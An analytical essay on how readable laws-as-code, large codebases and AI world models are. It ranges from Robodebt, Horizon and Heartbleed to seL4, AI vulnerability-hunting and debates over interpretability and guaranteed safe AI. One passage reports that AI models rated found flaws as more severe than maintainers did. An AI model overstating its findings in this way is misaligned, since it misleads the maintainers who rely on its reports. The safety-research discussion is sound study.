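The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider creating a body to audit them. It also recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation accompany the proposal to Cabinet. The recommendation on legal advice would have done more to stop Robodebt, because the experts inside government already understood the rule.

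Such problems continue. In October 2026, Australia resumed cancelling some people's benefit payments as a penalty, despite welfare groups' warnings of unresolved legal concerns, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026).

**Catala** is a programming language designed to make law and code easy to compare. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced it in 2021. The programmer copies in the statute, article by article, and writes the code for each passage directly below it. A lawyer can then check a few lines of code at a time against the passage above them.

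Statutes usually give a general rule and put its exceptions elsewhere, sometimes many pages later. Catala keeps this structure. Its basic expression has the form

$$\langle\, e_1, \ldots, e_n \mid c \vdash v \,\rangle,$$

where $e_1$ to $e_n$ are exceptions, $c$ is the condition for the general rule and $v$ is its result. The program evaluates it as follows:

1. If exactly one exception applies, use that exception's result.
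2. If two or more apply, stop and report a conflict.
3. If none applies and $c$ is true, use $v$.
4. If none applies and $c$ is false, return no result.

XCON silently chose the more specific rule when two matched, and Cyc weighed the arguments on each side. Catala reports the conflict without choosing a rule, which suits law better because a conflict may mean that the legislature left something undecided and a person needs to settle it. However, a Catala program reports a conflict only when it runs on a case that triggers one, so the people writing it still need good test cases.

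When Merigoux and colleagues translated the French rules on family benefits into Catala, they found a bug in the official implementation. Merigoux also worked with Protzenko and Raphaël Monat on France's income tax. The tax authority calculated it using a program in a language from 1990, with handwritten workarounds in another language. The researchers had to reverse-engineer the system to learn exactly what it computed. They then wrote a modern replacement for the old compiler and tested it against the authority's private test cases. The tax rules were explicit, but their meaning depended partly on code outside them, as Cyc's answers depended on its search settings.

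Catala would have put Robodebt's averaging step next to a statute about fortnightly income, and MiDAS's rule about unanswered questionnaires next to a definition of fraud that requires intent. A lawyer would almost certainly have noticed both mismatches, but Catala could not have made officials act on the lawyer's advice.

Other "rules as code" projects go further and try to write the law and the program together. New Zealand's government tested this in 2018 by having policy staff, legal drafters and programmers work on the same rules. Drafters who run test cases before a law passes can still change the law if the answers look wrong. An early test with real pay dates might have caught the Universal Credit problem if it had included a month ending on a Saturday. OpenFisca, which began in France in 2011, lets people outside government run tax and benefit formulas for households of their choice.

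**Testing a system from outside** is another option when the code is secret. Nel Escher and Nikola Banovic did this in 2020 with an online tool that tells American households whether they are likely to qualify for benefits. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate test households, in this case modelled on census data.
2. Have a program enter each household into the tool and record the answer.
3. Write the official eligibility guidelines as separate code, and calculate what the answer should be.
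4. Compare the two and examine the disagreements.

The audit found major errors in the tool, along with example households that reproduced them. A household wrongly found ineligible by such a tool may never apply, and so has no decision to appeal. When the audit and the tool disagree, the auditors may have misread the guidelines, so someone has to check the legal text each time. The method finds wrong answers without needing a record of how the tool reached them, but the tool's owner still has to locate the faulty line.

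### Medicaid's work requirements

American states have to add a large new set of rules to their benefit systems. A federal law of July 2025 requires many adults on Medicaid to show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service, unless they are exempt. States have to start by 1 January 2027, although the federal government can give some of them more time. Georgia already had a work requirement, and Nebraska announced that it would start in May 2026.

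The law requires states to use data they already have before asking people for documents. Someone can also qualify by earning at least $580 a month, which is 80 times the federal minimum hourly wage of $7.25. But state wage records are usually quarterly, a limitation that caused trouble in Michigan. Suppose two people each have $1,740 on record for the first quarter. One earned $580 every month, and the other earned all $1,740 in January, so only the first person met the threshold every month. A state that spreads the wages evenly across the quarter will wrongly credit the second person for February and March, while a state that refuses to use quarterly records will have to ask the first person for payslips.

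The law explicitly allows income to be averaged over six months for seasonal workers. Averaging, which was unlawful in Robodebt, is therefore correct for some Medicaid recipients but not others, and a program must determine who counts as a seasonal worker to apply it properly.

People can again lose their benefits because they didn't reply to a notice. When a state can't confirm that someone meets the requirement, it has to send a notice and allow 30 days for a reply before ending coverage. This is longer than MiDAS allowed, but the extra time helps only if people receive the notice and understand it. When Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018, about 18,000 people lost coverage within months. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found in 2019 that more than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt, and that many had not heard of it.

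Existing systems have also made errors under the old rules. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Tennessee had unlawfully ended people's Medicaid coverage, in part because its eligibility system, TEDS, had not considered every category under which they might qualify. Deloitte, the consulting firm that built TEDS, had contracts for eligibility systems in 25 states at the time, according to KFF Health News. If one firm misreads the new law, the same error could therefore appear in several states at once. States could reduce that risk by publishing their rules and a shared set of test households before they end anyone's coverage, so that legal aid lawyers could check the systems' results without suing to get them.

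## Large software codebases

Source code is the fairest baseline for judging large knowledge bases. It is fully explicit, people choose the names in it, and the computer runs it as written, even when the programmer meant something else. Millions of people read code for a living, far more than have ever learned CycL or description logic, and they have much better tools for searching, testing and correcting it.

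Code is harder to read than an ontology in one respect, because the effect of a line can depend on what the program did earlier. Even so, if trained readers with good tools overlook serious errors in code, readers are unlikely to find the errors in a knowledge base of similar size just because it is plainly worded.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones and most servers, has about 40 million lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 56 working years to read it, somewhat longer than Cyc would take.

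### How much of programming is reading

Programmers spend roughly half their time or more working out what existing code does. In *Measuring program comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues recorded the computer activity of 78 professionals at two Chinese IT companies over 3,148 working hours. On average, the developers spent 58% of their time on comprehension, and senior developers spent a smaller share than junior ones. That includes time on web pages and documents, and the researchers inferred what the developers were doing from mouse and keyboard activity.

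Other estimates range from about 50% to 70%. *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) timed 34 software changes and found a median of 50%, with wide variation between changes. *GazePrinter* (2026) asked programmers how long they would need to understand a new codebase, and 14 said hours while eight said days.

Spending much of their time reading code doesn't prove that developers fail to understand it, since they may just be careful. Levy and Feitelson, in *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, point out that most research on comprehension uses short snippets. They interviewed experienced developers, architects and managers, who need to understand both code and whole systems, and concluded that understanding one is a different activity from understanding the other. Their distinction is close to the one between global and local readability.

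### What reviewers find

In most large projects, a second programmer reads each change before the project accepts it. In a 2009 paper, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius classified 759 defects that reviewers found in nine industrial reviews and 23 student reviews. They reported that 75% of these defects had no effect on what the software visibly did, but made the code harder to understand and change, through problems such as unclear names and awkward structure. At Microsoft, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird found in 2013 that developers and managers expected reviews mainly to catch defects, but only about one review comment in seven concerned one.

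Reviewers are therefore good at keeping each part readable. To find out how much they miss, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers in 2013 to review a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones were not reliably better.

Security specialists audited curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, in 2016, when it had about 120,000 lines of code. Over the next six years, people reported 71 more vulnerabilities. According to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, 42 of them were already in the code that the specialists had audited. The audit missed at least that many, since others may still have been undiscovered.

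### Heartbleed

The best-known flaw of this kind was in OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use to encrypt traffic. Its "heartbeat" feature let one computer check that another was still connected. The first computer sent a short message and stated its length, and the second sent the message back. OpenSSL handled a request roughly as follows:

1. Read the stated length.
2. Set aside enough memory for a reply of that length.
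3. Copy that many bytes into the reply, starting from the beginning of the message.
4. Send the reply.

None of these steps compared the stated length with the message's actual length. An attacker could send the four letters "bird" and state a length of 64,000. The server would then return "bird" followed by the next 63,996 bytes in its memory, which might include passwords or the server's private encryption key.

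The line `memcpy(bp, pl, payload)` did the copying. Any C programmer can read it as "copy `payload` bytes from `pl` to `bp`", but the name `payload` doesn't show that the number came from a stranger and that nobody had checked it. The main fix was a short test that discards any request whose stated length is too long.

Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the feature, later said that he and the reviewer had both missed the check. OpenSSL added the code on 31 December 2011 and released it the following March. Anyone could read it, but the flaw did not become public until 7 April 2014, more than two years later. Neel Mehta of Google had found it by working through the code, and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish company, found it separately while improving a testing tool.

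Automatic tools could have found Heartbleed much earlier. Coverity, a widely used program for finding bugs, had missed it because it did not treat the length as coming from outside. Its engineers soon added a rule that treats such numbers as untrusted, and Coverity then reported the flaw. In 2015, Hanno Böck showed that a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds software many slightly altered inputs, could find Heartbleed in about six hours. In both cases, somebody had to direct the tool to the right kind of problem.

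### How long flaws survive

Heartbleed was found quickly by OpenSSL's standards. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated that the average vulnerability in open-source software survives for about four years, ranging from about two years in the Chromium browser to about seven in OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so with an average of four years, the share still undiscovered after $t$ years is

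$$e^{-t/4}.$$

Half would be gone after 2.8 years, but about 8% would last more than ten.

In 2010, Jonathan Corbet put the average lifetime of a security flaw in the Linux kernel at about five years. Kees Cook got about the same result for 2011 to 2016 in *Security bug lifetime* (2016), using the Ubuntu security team's records of when each flaw entered the code.

A later analysis published by the investment firm Pebblebed covers about 125,000 Linux kernel bugs, most of them not vulnerabilities. When developers fix a bug, they often record which earlier change caused it, so a program can calculate how long the bug lasted. The average was 2.1 years. *Race conditions*, which occur when two parts of a program run in an unexpected order, lasted more than twice as long as other bugs. One would expect this if people find it harder to read parts in combination than one at a time, although Alexopoulos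 and colleagues found no significant difference in lifetime between types of vulnerability within a project.

The analysis also identified 117 reviewers who caught bugs nearly twice as fast as everyone else. If their speed reflects their knowledge of the kernel, and not just the code they reviewed, the kernel's readability depends partly on a small group of people.

All these averages leave out flaws that nobody has found yet. According to FAUN.dev's *There are kernel bugs in your system*, people found 69% of the bugs introduced in 2022 within a year. The data can't include bugs from 2022 that will take ten years to find, so this figure may not show a real improvement.

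### Horizon and the branch accounts

Unlike OpenSSL's code, the code of Horizon, the accounting system that Britain's Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999, was not public. Fujitsu ran the system, and the subpostmasters who managed most branches had to repay any shortfall it showed unless they could prove they weren't to blame.

In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen failed to close, and each time the subpostmaster pressed a key, Horizon recorded the delivery again. It recorded four deliveries in all, so the branch appeared £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found 112 such cases at 88 branches over five years.

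Another fault, which affected about 60 branches in 2010, made a discrepancy disappear from a branch's screen but left it in the Post Office's central accounts. Staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss it, and their notes recorded a concern that publicity could affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's figures.

Fujitsu's engineers could read the code and kept a log of known errors. They could also add transactions to a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office denied for years. The Post Office could request a branch's full records from Fujitsu, but often prosecuted people without doing so. Subpostmasters could see only recent transactions from their own branch. From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Much of the evidence of faults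 was in Fujitsu's log, which the accused could not see.

That changed when 555 people sued the Post Office. Their expert could examine Fujitsu's error log and support records, and in December 2019 the judge ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". These records probably helped the claimants more than the source code would have, because they described what had already gone wrong.

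Around 1,000 people had been wrongly convicted by then, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The public inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, concluded that Post Office bosses maintained that Horizon was accurate when they should have known it was faulty. That volume covers the human impact and compensation, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) treats what executives knew, and when, as a separate topic. The rest of the report would be published no earlier than September 2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

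The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had held 226 days of hearings and reviewed over 270,000 documents by the time the first volume of its report came out (HJA's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*). A computer could have replayed a disputed transaction in seconds, but most of the inquiry's work was to establish what people had known and why they had trusted the system.

### Tests, types and history

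Explicit code still has large practical advantages, because programs can work on it too. Developers write tests that run the code and compare the results with the right answers, and curl had 1,550 of them by 2022. Tests make it much safer to correct an error, because a change that breaks something else will often fail one. XCON's maintainers, who changed about a dozen rules every working day, would have found such a collection useful. But a test can only check a case that somebody has thought of, and OpenSSL had no test for a heartbeat with a false length.

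*Types* declare what kind of value each variable holds, so the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can reject a program that tries to add a name to a date. Some newer languages also prevent a program from reading memory outside the intended area, which would have stopped Heartbleed. These languages still allow errors in a program's logic, like the one that made Horizon record a delivery four times.

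Version history helps developers trace faults. Suppose one version of a program works, the next release doesn't, and there are 16,000 changes between them. A developer can test the version halfway between the two, see which half contains the fault, and repeat the process on that half. Fourteen tests are enough to find the change responsible, without reading the other 15,999. Wikidata's edit history records who changed what, but it is less useful for tracing errors because most errors in Wikidata have no automatic test.

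### Proof at small scale

For a small enough program, people can do better than testing and prove that it does what its specification requires. The leading example is seL4, an operating-system kernel designed in Australia. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, gives these figures for the original proof:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines |
| C code covered by the proof | 7,500 lines |
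| Assembly code, not covered | 600 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| Design, documentation, coding and proof | about 25 person-years |

Testing found 16 defects in the C code, and later work on the proof found another 144. A computer checked every step of the proof, so people can predict seL4's behaviour from its specification, which is much shorter and simpler than a full account of what the code does at each moment.

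The seL4 proof has about 27 lines for every line of code it covers. At the same effort per line as seL4, the Linux kernel would take about 115,000 person-years. Part of the work on seL4 was new research that later projects can reuse, and AI could make proofs much easier to write. But Linux was not designed to be easy to prove correct, and nobody has written a full specification of what it should do.

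*seL4*, the team's account of the original proof, states that the proof assumed the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the kernel were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the machine code matches the C code. They also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs can access what. The guarantee still depends on the remaining assumptions and on the specification. If MiDAS's specification had defined an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, a perfect proof would have confirmed that the program made that finding every time.

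### AI systems that read code

AI systems can now search a large codebase for flaws that human readers have missed for years. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a run in which an automated system found and validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that would let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. The system also wrote a patch for each flaw. The run cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* that about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion.

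Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its own search of open-source software. By 2 November 2026 they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by its models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside review, so the stages are not a simple sequence.

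The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 6%. But Anthropic counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. A test on curl in May 2026 gave a much worse result, though it produced too few reports to give a reliable rate. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, reported five vulnerabilities. Curl's security team checked them for a few hours and confirmed only one, according to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. Three were false alarms about behaviour that the documentation explained, and the other was an ordinary bug.

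The models also tend to overstate how serious a flaw is. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also questioned the confirmation rate because Anthropic had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed. This is weaker evidence, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when replacing it with an edited version.

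### Whether machine readers remove the limit

AI models have helped people find flaws faster, and reading 40 million lines of code is now less of an obstacle than it was. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Stenberg (2026) writes that curl now receives a high volume of good reports from researchers who use AI.

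Much of the work has moved to checking and repair. Outside firms had not reviewed 31,590 of the possible flaws Anthropic found. At one working day each, reviewing them would take one person about 126 years. One day may be a fair average, because CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) states that even a low-quality report can take hours or days to evaluate. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they need more time to write patches.

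This backlog may be temporary. A model can reproduce a crash, write a patch and run the tests, and companies that scan their own code already patch much faster than volunteers. In three weeks, customers of one Anthropic tool used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. As people come to trust these steps, they could review fewer of them by hand.

Human judgement will probably be hardest for machines to replace where the right behaviour isn't obvious. If a program crashes or lets a stranger log in as an administrator, almost everyone agrees that something is wrong, so a model can confirm the flaw by demonstrating it. Robodebt's averaging rule ran without crashing, and a machine would have needed the statute as well as the code to recognise the error. An official would still have had to be convinced to act.

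People may also understand less of the code as machines read more of it. Participants in *GazePrinter* already turned to AI more often than to search engines or colleagues when they had a programming problem. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, helped programmers work on unfamiliar code more than it helped them understand it. A team could therefore end up with fewer bugs but nobody who can judge whether the next change is a good idea.

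## Hand-written labels and learned world models

People chose the names in the Linux kernel and in Cyc, and readers rely on those names. An AI system that learns from data builds knowledge of how things are and what causes what, which researchers call its *world model*, but nobody names the parts of that model. Some researchers therefore want AI to use explicit models with parts that people can recognise. Others suspect that explicit models look readable mainly because of their names.

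### The sprinkler network without its names

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, starts from a small network of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl made famous. In this network, the season affects both the chance of rain and the use of a sprinkler. Either can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

Wentworth's point is that the mathematics ignores these names. The table replaces them with random strings, and its last column gives another situation, also Wentworth's, that fits the same arrows:

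| Original name | Random string | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Season | vx2 | Season |
| Sprinkler | kq7 | Cool bedroom |
| Rain | mj4 | Exercise |
| Wet pavement | tb9 | Good sleep |
| Slippery pavement | zr5 | Productive next day |

Suppose that in summer kq7 and mj4 are independent, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and that tb9 happens exactly when at least one of them does. The probability of tb9 is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.55. If tb9 has happened, the probability of mj4 is 0.1 / 0.55, or about 18%. The program does the same calculation whether this result means that it probably didn't rain or that someone who slept well probably didn't exercise.

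Someone who had only the strings and the arrows could not work out the original names. They couldn't even tell which of kq7 and mj4 is rain, because both have the same position in the network.

Wentworth thinks that interpreting a model means connecting its parts to things in the world, and that labelling the parts doesn't do this. Somebody still has to check that a node called "tree" responds to trees and to nothing else, just as they would for an unnamed neuron in a neural network. Wentworth even considers it somewhat lucky that neural networks succeeded, because their unlabelled parts at least don't give anyone a false sense of understanding.

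The complaint is much older than deep learning. In 1976 Drew McDermott (not the John McDermott who began XCON) criticised AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do, since calling a procedure UNDERSTAND doesn't make it understand anything. He suggested replacing the key names with meaningless ones to see whether the programmer still admired the program. Changing "happiness is a state of mind" to "happiness is a G1073" makes it stop looking like knowledge, but doesn't change what the program can do with it.

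Some evidence from hand-built systems supports this. In Horridge's trial run, the biologist seemed to understand a proof but had guessed from the names, and many names in SNOMED CT don't match their definitions.

### Where a label comes from

Several people who replied to Wentworth thought this made hand-built models sound worse than they are. Alex Khripin pointed out that in an ordinary engineered system, the value of "season" may come from a calendar and the value of "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. An engineer can look up the source and work out when it will be wrong. Khripin's example was a tree detector that looks for green pixels. It is a poor detector, but anyone who reads the code can tell that it will fail on bare trees in winter. A neural network might learn to override a faulty valve sensor and so be more accurate, but it would be hard to predict when it would do this.

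Wentworth answered that the green-pixel program isn't interpretable as a tree detector, because it doesn't reliably detect trees. Both seem right, because they are asking for different things. Another commenter, Ash Gray, distinguished how a model's parts produce its output from whether those parts match the things they are named after. An engineer repairing the detector needs to know that it counts green pixels. The code would show that even if the variable were called G1073, while the name "tree" would only mislead the engineer.

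Wentworth extended the argument to large programs written by people, where variables also come to mean something other than what their names suggest. In the code behind Heartbleed, for example, the variable `payload` held an unchecked length. But Wentworth accepted that the problem is much worse in systems generated by a program than in hand-written ones of the same size. In a hand-built model, somebody chose what each node would represent and usually decided how data would reach it.

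That concession gives the defenders of hand-built models most of what they wanted. Wentworth replied that nobody can write by hand a model that does everything a deep learning system does. A fair comparison would be with an explicit model that was also learned, and no human would have written its labels.

Another commenter argued that even a learned model is easier to understand if its structure limits what it can compute. Suppose researchers discovered that a neural network was running a known inference algorithm on a huge Bayesian network. That would be great progress, even if they couldn't read the Bayesian network itself. People who build a Bayesian network directly know the algorithm from the start, and have fewer places to search for unwanted computations. Wentworth found this a decent argument and accepted part of it. QMR-DT is a reason for some caution, since its approximations could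 change the network for each patient. Its developers could at least write down what the approximation did.

### Five parts or a trillion

The writer gwern proposed the maxim that any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful. Tan Zhi Xuan offered three counterexamples in *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*: Unity, a game engine that simulates physical objects; RenderMan, Pixar's program for calculating how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics across the world. Each is too complex for any one person to understand completely, but people built it, can work on its parts and find it very useful.

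Xuan, who was working on probabilistic programming at MIT, also distinguished readable structure from readable names. A program can learn a model restricted to forms that people designed to be meaningful. One such system describes a series of measurements as a combination of trends, cycles and sudden changes, so a user can see whether the series is probably periodic. The names in such a model may still be uninformative, but language models had begun to restore meaningful names to deliberately scrambled code, and Xuan expected the same methods to work on learned programs.

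These are good counterexamples to gwern's maxim, but they are weaker evidence about general world models, because a renderer's programmers already knew the laws of optics and could compare its pictures with photographs. Xuan agreed that the hard part is getting a program to build such models itself.

Steve Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designs that resemble the human brain, takes a position between Xuan's and Wentworth's. He argues that an explicit model with five unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same task, but that neither would be easy to interpret if the numbers were a trillion and a quadrillion. He thought the title of Wentworth's essay should have said that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too. In a later exchange he compared an image classifier with 100 million weights to one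 written as five million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names, and said the Python would be only slightly less inscrutable.

Byrnes also doubts that labels could cover everything in a model of the whole world. Such a model would have to include the hunches that guide a great physicist through a problem, and it isn't clear what English words a program could attach to those. 1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, goes further, arguing that the inscrutability has little to do with deep learning and that a better alternative is probably not possible.

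The earlier cases mostly support Byrnes. MYCIN had hundreds of well-named rules, and even its developers struggled to explain some of them. But his two examples are very far apart, and SNOMED CT and the Linux kernel fall between them. People with good tools can still trace and correct a great deal in both systems.

### Why Byrnes still wants the largest legible model

Byrnes also wants somebody to build the biggest and best human-readable world model possible, as a reference for interpreting the world model that the AI learns. He doesn't expect the human-readable one to become the AI's own world model.

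In 2021 he suggested paying Cycorp to make Cyc public. He guessed that this would cost tens of millions of dollars, while stressing that he hadn't asked the company and wasn't an expert on interpretability. Researchers would use Cyc roughly as follows:

1. Find a part of the trained model that seems to correspond to a Cyc concept, such as "screen door".
2. Look up what Cyc contains about the concept, for example that air can pass through a screen door.
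3. Check whether the trained model treats those assertions as true.
4. If many of them fail, go back and look for a mistake in the match.

Ordinary English would be a less precise reference than Cyc, because an English word can have dozens of meanings, while Cyc has a separate symbol for each. Byrnes left open how to carry out the third step.

The sprinkler network shows why size would matter. Its five arrows could describe wet pavements or good sleep equally well. If the network also said that mj4 wets the roof and fills the rivers while kq7 does neither, it could no longer describe sleep, and mj4 would clearly stand for rain. With millions of such facts, very few wrong interpretations would still fit. This partly answers Wentworth, since the parts of a large enough structure can be identified without their labels. However, this works only where the knowledge base and the trained model mostly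 agree, and Cyc's defaults have many exceptions.

Byrnes (2022), in *A better open-source human-legible world-model*, widened the proposal to any public model with clear labels and few errors. He also suggested a tool to automatically match its entries with variables inside a language model. He expected the match to be fuzzy, with several entries corresponding to several variables, and said he had no idea whether it would work.

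By his January 2026 revision, Byrnes had no special attachment to Cyc and preferred machine learning if it could do the job better and more cheaply. He gave the project three stars out of five. He estimated about a 50% chance that future programmers wouldn't use even an excellent model, or would find it only slightly better than a mediocre one.

### Explicit world models in safety plans

Other researchers want the explicit model to be part of the safety case. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Xuan, described a family of approaches they called *guaranteed safe AI*. In these approaches, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

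Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir that can take another 30 units of water. In the world model, rain adds at most 8 units a day and the gates can release 10. The verifier can then prove that the reservoir will never overflow if the gates stay open. But if the model's author forgot about melting snow, which adds 5 units a day in spring, the water can rise by 3 units a day and the reservoir can overflow after ten days, even though every step of the proof is correct. The variable for incoming water might well be called "inflow", and a reviewer reading that name could easily assume it included melting snow.

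The seL4 proof also depended on assumptions about the world outside the program, but hardware is far easier to describe than a river valley or a society. Byrnes objected to this kind of plan in 2024, arguing that nobody can encode the real world in a formal proof system. The objection seems decisive against a complete guarantee about an AI that acts everywhere, but it is weaker for a narrow task, where engineers already rely on models with safety margins. Dalrymple and colleagues also want world models to represent uncertainty, and if the model is explicit, a hydrologist can at least ask whether it accounts for snow.

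Thane Ruthenis hopes to get a readable world model out of machine learning. His 2023 essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that researchers could make an AI safe by understanding only its world model, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. For example, they could keep the world model, discard the rest of the AI, and train a new decision-making part to pursue goals defined using concepts found in the model.

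Ruthenis has two main reasons for thinking this is feasible. The first is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because the world makes those concepts efficient. The second is that many other parts of an AI have to use its world model, so the knowledge in it should have a consistent format. Researchers who worked out the format could read the whole model at once instead of one piece at a time.

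The essay also gives evidence against this. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's answers to prompts about the tower fitted the change, but it didn't mention the tower when prompted about Rome. In a knowledge graph, a single triple would have supported both kinds of answer. Ruthenis suspects that the researchers missed a shared store of knowledge, or that a unified world model appears only in more capable systems.

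In 2025 Ruthenis proposed developing methods to produce a world model separate from any agent and written in something like a programming language. It would have clearly divided modules, so people could go straight to the ones they cared about. Automatic methods would do everything except the final reading.

One critic replied that human labour would still be the bottleneck. The critic expected that developing the automatic methods would take so much research that AI would have to do most of it, and by then the plan would come too late to guide human researchers. Ruthenis expected the reading to take far less work than building the next generation of language models. Another critic doubted that a readable model could compete. This critic argued that even within science, much of a researcher's progress comes from judgement the researcher can't explain. The critic guessed, with huge uncertainty,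 that a readable world model extracted from a future GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6.

In 2024, Byrnes had raised a different worry about a similar project. An efficient method for learning structured world models might let many more people build powerful AI, which would be dangerous if nobody yet knew how to control its goals.

Ruthenis's argument also contains a tension. He expects a unified world model partly because everything is connected to everything else. In his example, an AI plays chess with someone while arguing with them, and the argument affects how well they play. But if distant parts of the model affect each other so much, someone who reads only the chess module will miss some of the reasons for a move.

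### Knowledge bases written by language models

When Byrnes proposed buying Cyc, gwern replied that language models could already generate much of its contents. Byrnes was surprised that a program could supply clear labels. He had expected people to write hundreds of thousands of them, including one for "friend" in the Quaker sense.

In the work gwern cited, Peter West and colleagues used GPT-3 in 2021 to generate about 6.5 million statements about everyday causes and effects. Human judges accepted roughly 79% of a sample. A second model then filtered out the doubtful statements, leaving about 2.5 million, and the acceptance rate rose to about 96%. The rate was about 87% for a similar collection written by paid online workers. So a program's statements can be as readable as people's and more often acceptable, at least when judged one at a time.

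*GPTKB*, by Yujia Hu, Simon Razniewski and colleagues, is much larger. The team asked GPT-4o mini to state everything it could about one person, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, as triples. They then did the same for each new entity in the answers, and repeated the process. This produced over 100 million triples about 2.9 million entities. A later version of similar size, made with GPT-4.1, cost about $14,000, or roughly a seventieth of a cent per triple. By Lenat's figures, Cyc cost almost $7 per assertion, although many of its assertions are general rules and took far more thought than a triple.

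When the team compared a sample of triples from the first version with web search results, they could confirm only about a third. Most of the others were plausible, but several per cent were false, which would mean millions of false triples in the whole knowledge base. It was also inconsistent, recording many marriages for only one partner and listing some entities under more than one name. Stronger models would make fewer errors, but 100 million triples are still too many for one person to check.

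GPTKB contains what the model wrote when asked, and the model may use different knowledge in other situations, so GPTKB also doesn't show how the model works internally. Byrnes could use such a collection as a reference if people or other programs checked it, but he couldn't use it to find out what any part of the model represents.

Researchers who build knowledge bases still think people need to check them. Over 50 of these researchers met at an AI conference in 2025 to discuss a successor to Cyc. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) describe the result in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*. They want a public collection of knowledge that humans can examine and verify, with a source for each piece and a description of the context in which it applies. Engineers would install modules from it as easily as they install a software library.

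This would fix some of the faults of earlier systems. MYCIN's rules lacked reasons, and outsiders couldn't inspect most of Cyc. Chaudhri and colleagues also recognise that the same word can have different meanings. "Contains" describes one relation in "a bottle contains wine" and another in "wine contains alcohol", and a program that treated them as the same could draw false conclusions. Combining modules from many authors would make this problem more likely. Under the proposal, contributors would try to keep the modules consistent where possible, but consistency alone wouldn't have kept the children out of the hospital's medicine store, because none of those rules contradicted another.

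### Interactions without a human author

That problem applies fully to learned world models, because it arises from statements combining, regardless of who or what wrote them. Xuan hopes for learned models made of modules that people can understand, verify and edit. Good modules would limit the number of combinations, but someone would still have to check what the modules do together.

Clancey could spend hours with the people who had written a MYCIN clause when its meaning was unclear, but when a program names a node in a learned model, there is nobody to ask what the name was supposed to mean. The name is a guess about what the node responds to, and people have to test it, preferably on unusual cases as well as typical ones.

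Wrong guesses also add up when parts combine, as exceptions do in Cyc's long arguments. An explanation that mentions 50 nodes is much more likely to get a name wrong than one that mentions five, and even with the error it could still read well.

Comparing the model with a large human-written reference, as Byrnes suggests, would catch some of these mistakes. It would help least with concepts that no human has thought of, which are what Byrnes most expects from very capable AI. The reference would have no entry for them, and a short English name would mean little to anyone who hadn't spent years studying the idea.
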